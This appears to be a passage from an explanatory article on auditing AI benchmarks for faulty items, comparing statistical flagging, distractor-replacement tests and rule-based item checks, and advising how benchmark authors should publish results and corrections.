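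Items without a flag can also be faulty. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items (about 710) and 3% of the unflagged items (about 550) to be wrong or open to dispute. If these judgments are right, the method found only slightly more than half of the faulty items.

Most of the evidence also comes from items that ask which of two or more replies to a prompt is better. The method flagged 842 of about 14,600 such items, but only 32 of roughly 6,400 factual questions. Two thirds of all the flags were in one benchmark, RM-Bench, whose hardest part pairs a very brief reply, marked as better, with a detailed reply that contains a deliberate error. In one pair, the prompt asks for a program, and the reply marked as better restates the request in a single sentence, while the one marked as worse contains a working program. Ordinary multiple-choice tests don't contain pairs like these, so the 95% figure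 may not apply to them.

The faults in the factual questions are more familiar. In all 16 MATH items that the researchers reviewed, two options gave the same answer in different notation, such as 20 and 20%. In an item from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the task is to work out how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer marked correct is 150, and the right answer, 240, is not among the options.

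### How many models does the method need?

Testers can get similar results without fitting any curves. They can rank the items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the key. Among the 200 most suspicious items on that list, 91.5% had a wrong key, only 3.5 points fewer than with the two fits. The table shows how both methods did on the 100 most suspicious items as Land and Bikel reduced the number of models:

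| Models | Wrong keys found by fitting twice | Wrong keys found by counting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models or fewer, curve fitting offers no real advantage. In the last row, the simpler method counts disagreement among all seven models. The researchers left out models whose right and wrong answers nearly matched another model's to reduce the effect of shared errors, but they acknowledge that the remaining 114 still aren't independent.

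### When strong models are wrong together

The method assumes that better models agree with a correct answer key more often. This fails when weak models guess and strong models choose the same plausible distractor, because the strong models then agree with the key less often even though it is correct. The models' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish this case from a wrong key.

Six of the 165 GPQA-Diamond items had a positive Δℓ, which Land and Bikel attribute to distractors of this kind. But they treated every answer key in that benchmark as correct, because only specialists can check the keys, so some of the six keys may be wrong.

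A wrong answer key can also go undetected if it matches a shared belief, as in the example of Jupiter's moons. The curve then rises with ability, so the item passes.

The method can't assess an item that every model gets wrong, because both curves can lie flat at zero and fit the answers perfectly, making Δℓ 0. Land and Bikel removed 27 such items before fitting and read them by hand. They judged the marked answer to be wrong on 22 and the choice to be a matter of taste on the other five, so a tester should send such items straight to an expert. However, all 27 were comparisons between replies. *BioEVAL* points out that near-universal failure on a difficult factual test may also mean that the question is hard.

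Wrong keys can help show whether a model saw a benchmark's answers in training, since good judgement wouldn't lead it to agree with them often. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' replies, agreed with the flagged keys on 78% of the comparisons, while similar models averaged 38%. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public collections, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. We can't tell from its answers which explanation is right, but they suggest that its high scores partly reflect something other than good judgement.

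### Replacing the distractors with city names

Song and Park's test for individual items needs only a few small models. It replaces every distractor with the name of a city that has nothing to do with the question, which should make the key easy to pick. Average accuracy on the four benchmarks rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%. Human reviewers then examined the 30 items that models still missed:

| Reason for the failure | Items |
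|---|---|
| The stem is negative, so the cities are right answers too | 15 |
| One of the cities happens to be a plausible answer | 6 |
| The key is wrong | 3 |
| The story could continue in several ways | 3 |
| Other faults in the item | 3 |

The first two rows are faults in the test, which account for 21 of the 30 items. One stem asks which option is not part of an atom, so Paris is also a correct answer. Another asks where some people went to try blowfish, and Tokyo is a good answer.

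The other nine items may have real faults. In a question about rolling a die, software had turned the options 1/6, 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2 into dates such as "6-Jan". Another question asks for a biotic factor (one that involves living things), but the answer marked correct is the destruction of the ozone layer.

Song and Park compared the test with MMLU-Redux to see how many faults it misses. MMLU-Redux is a part of the MMLU benchmark that annotators checked by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), confirming errors against the question's original source where they could find it. The two studies share 373 items, nine of which the annotators had marked as faulty. The city-name test flagged two items, both among the nine. When Song and Park added a language model that looks for unclear questions and garbled options, the two methods together flagged 11 items, including four of the nine. With so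 few faulty items, these rates are very rough.

The test misses so much partly because it removes the distractors. If an item has two right answers, the second is removed with them, and the item passes. A wrong key can also pass if it is the right kind of answer. The invented item would offer 1983, Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. A model would choose 1983 because it is the only year, and the tester would not learn that it is the wrong year. The test is therefore suited to finding keys so strange or garbled that a model chooses an unrelated city instead.

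### Checking items against writing rules

A tester can also look for faults in the text of an item, without using models' answers to it. BenchMarker, the toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, applies 19 rules that educators use when they review examination questions. A language model judges each rule separately, after reading its definition, three items that break it and three that don't. These are some of the rules, with items from published benchmarks that break them:

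| Rule | Item that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The stem asks one clear question | "What are social?" |
| Only one option is the best answer | Where to get something woollen that nobody can wear: "fabric store" or "clothing factory" |
| Every distractor is plausible | A probability of 1.5 |
| All options have similar length and detail | Three short phrases beside a detailed description of a storm |
| Numbers are in order | 18, 22, 20, 30 and 28 cm |

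For the invented item, a good judge would object that 2020 is implausible. But no rule directly requires checking that the key is correct, so the judge could easily miss the key's wrong date.

To validate the judges, the researchers labelled 3,419 combinations of item and rule by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge, agreed with 82% of these labels, while a judge that never found a fault would have agreed with 74%. Cohen's κ, which allows for chance agreement much as Scott's π does, was 0.53. On 4,123 existing labels for university examination questions, Gemini agreed with 86%, less than the 93% that a judge that never found a fault would have achieved, and κ was 0.33.

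For each rule, BenchMarker uses the model that agreed best with people on that rule, which should help somewhat. The judges' stated confidence also helps identify their more reliable judgements. For Command R, an open model, κ rose from 0.37 across all judgements to 0.67 across the 31% in which it stated the highest possible confidence. Cost matters less, since checking an item against all 19 rules costs about 2 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10 to 15 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

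With 19 rules, even rare false alarms add up. If the judge for each rule wrongly objected to 5% of sound items, independently of the others, 62% of sound items would get at least one objection and 25% would get two or more. In the audit of 12 benchmarks, 83% of items broke at least two rules, the point at which educators consider an item unacceptable. That is too many items to show an expert where to start, so particular rules, such as the one against a second correct answer, are a better guide than the total number of rules broken.

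### Do writing errors change scores?

Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more writing rules and 83% on the rest. Accuracy was lower on the flawed items in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't fully explain the gap. However, some of these benchmarks had very few sound items, with only about a dozen in TruthfulQA. The writing errors also may not have caused the lower accuracy, since a difficult subject can lead to both awkward wording and wrong answers.

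Many violations seem to do little harm when people answer the questions. Moore (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, used an automatic checker to apply the same kind of rubric to 1,230 questions from medical licensing examinations, school mathematics and a university database course. He divided the errors into those that give away the answer, those that confuse the reader and those that change the format. Confusing errors, such as vague wording or a stem that doesn't ask a clear question, made people 14% to 29% slower. The other two kinds had no clear effect on speed. In the medical and mathematics questions, none of the three kinds was clearly linked to how many people answered correctly, though instructors rated the database questions as harder when they had confusing or format errors. An editor with limited time would therefore do best to fix the confusing errors first.

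Removing flawed items can change which model ranks first. When Balepur and colleagues dropped every item with two or more errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Dropping the same number of items at random changed the order less.

The new order isn't necessarily fairer. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, and it was the judge for seven of the 19 rules, more than any other model. If it tends to flag items that confuse it and that it therefore gets wrong, removing them would raise its score more than other models' scores. The tester could check this by repeating the comparison with judges that are not in the ranking.

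### Repairing the faulty items

In the TruthfulQA trial by Balepur and colleagues, language models repairing flawed items often left several errors in place or added new ones. Only 26% to 32% of the rewritten items had no errors. Because the same kind of fallible judge assessed the results, some of the "new" errors may be false alarms. The trial used a single simple prompt, so repeated rounds of checking and rewriting might work better. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that correcting MMLU automatically was also hard, even when the type of error was known.

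Deleting faulty items is safer, but it can leave a benchmark with a larger share of other faults. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag. Filtering reduced the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%, probably because the filter kept many of those items while removing others.

An expert can't repair every item by changing which option is marked correct. The question about apples needs a new option because the correct answer, 240, isn't on the list. After adding it, the expert has to check that the other options are still wrong and that 240 doesn't stand out from them. The tester then has to collect new answers.

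### What should a benchmark's authors publish?

A tester can repeat Land and Bikel's analysis with only a table showing which items each model got right. Land and Bikel put their models' answers and written justifications in Every Eval Ever, a shared store of evaluation results, and published a separate list of suspicious items. Others can add answers from new models and refit the curves without rerunning the old models.

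Auditing distractors requires more than a record of which answers were right or wrong. Evaluators should also publish the option each model chose, the order in which the options appeared and, where available, the probability of every option. They should name the exact version of each model and provide the prompt and the program that extracted the answers, since a bug in that program can look like a flaw in the questions or options.

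Each item also needs a record of where its question and key came from. One calculus problem asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels along its curved path. The textbook answer is 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option item, the key became 198.7 metres, although 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench, in which models compare two solutions, then copied the wrong key. Its two solutions give 198.7 and 202.7 metres, so neither is right. If every copy kept the original item's identifier, someone who corrected one could find the others.

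The authors should publish the experts' decisions and reasons for every item they reviewed, including those they cleared. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that statistical flags won't always match human judgement, for example when a question is ambiguous only in some cultures. The experts should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged items. If they find faults in 6 out of 200, about 3% of all unflagged items are probably faulty, and readers can use that rate to estimate how many errors remain.

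*Fantastic Bugs* also recommends running these checks before release, so that errors are caught before other benchmarks copy them. After release, every correction needs a new version number. If only the answer key has changed, the benchmark's authors can rescore old models from their saved choices. If an option has changed, they have to retest those models before comparing them with new ones.
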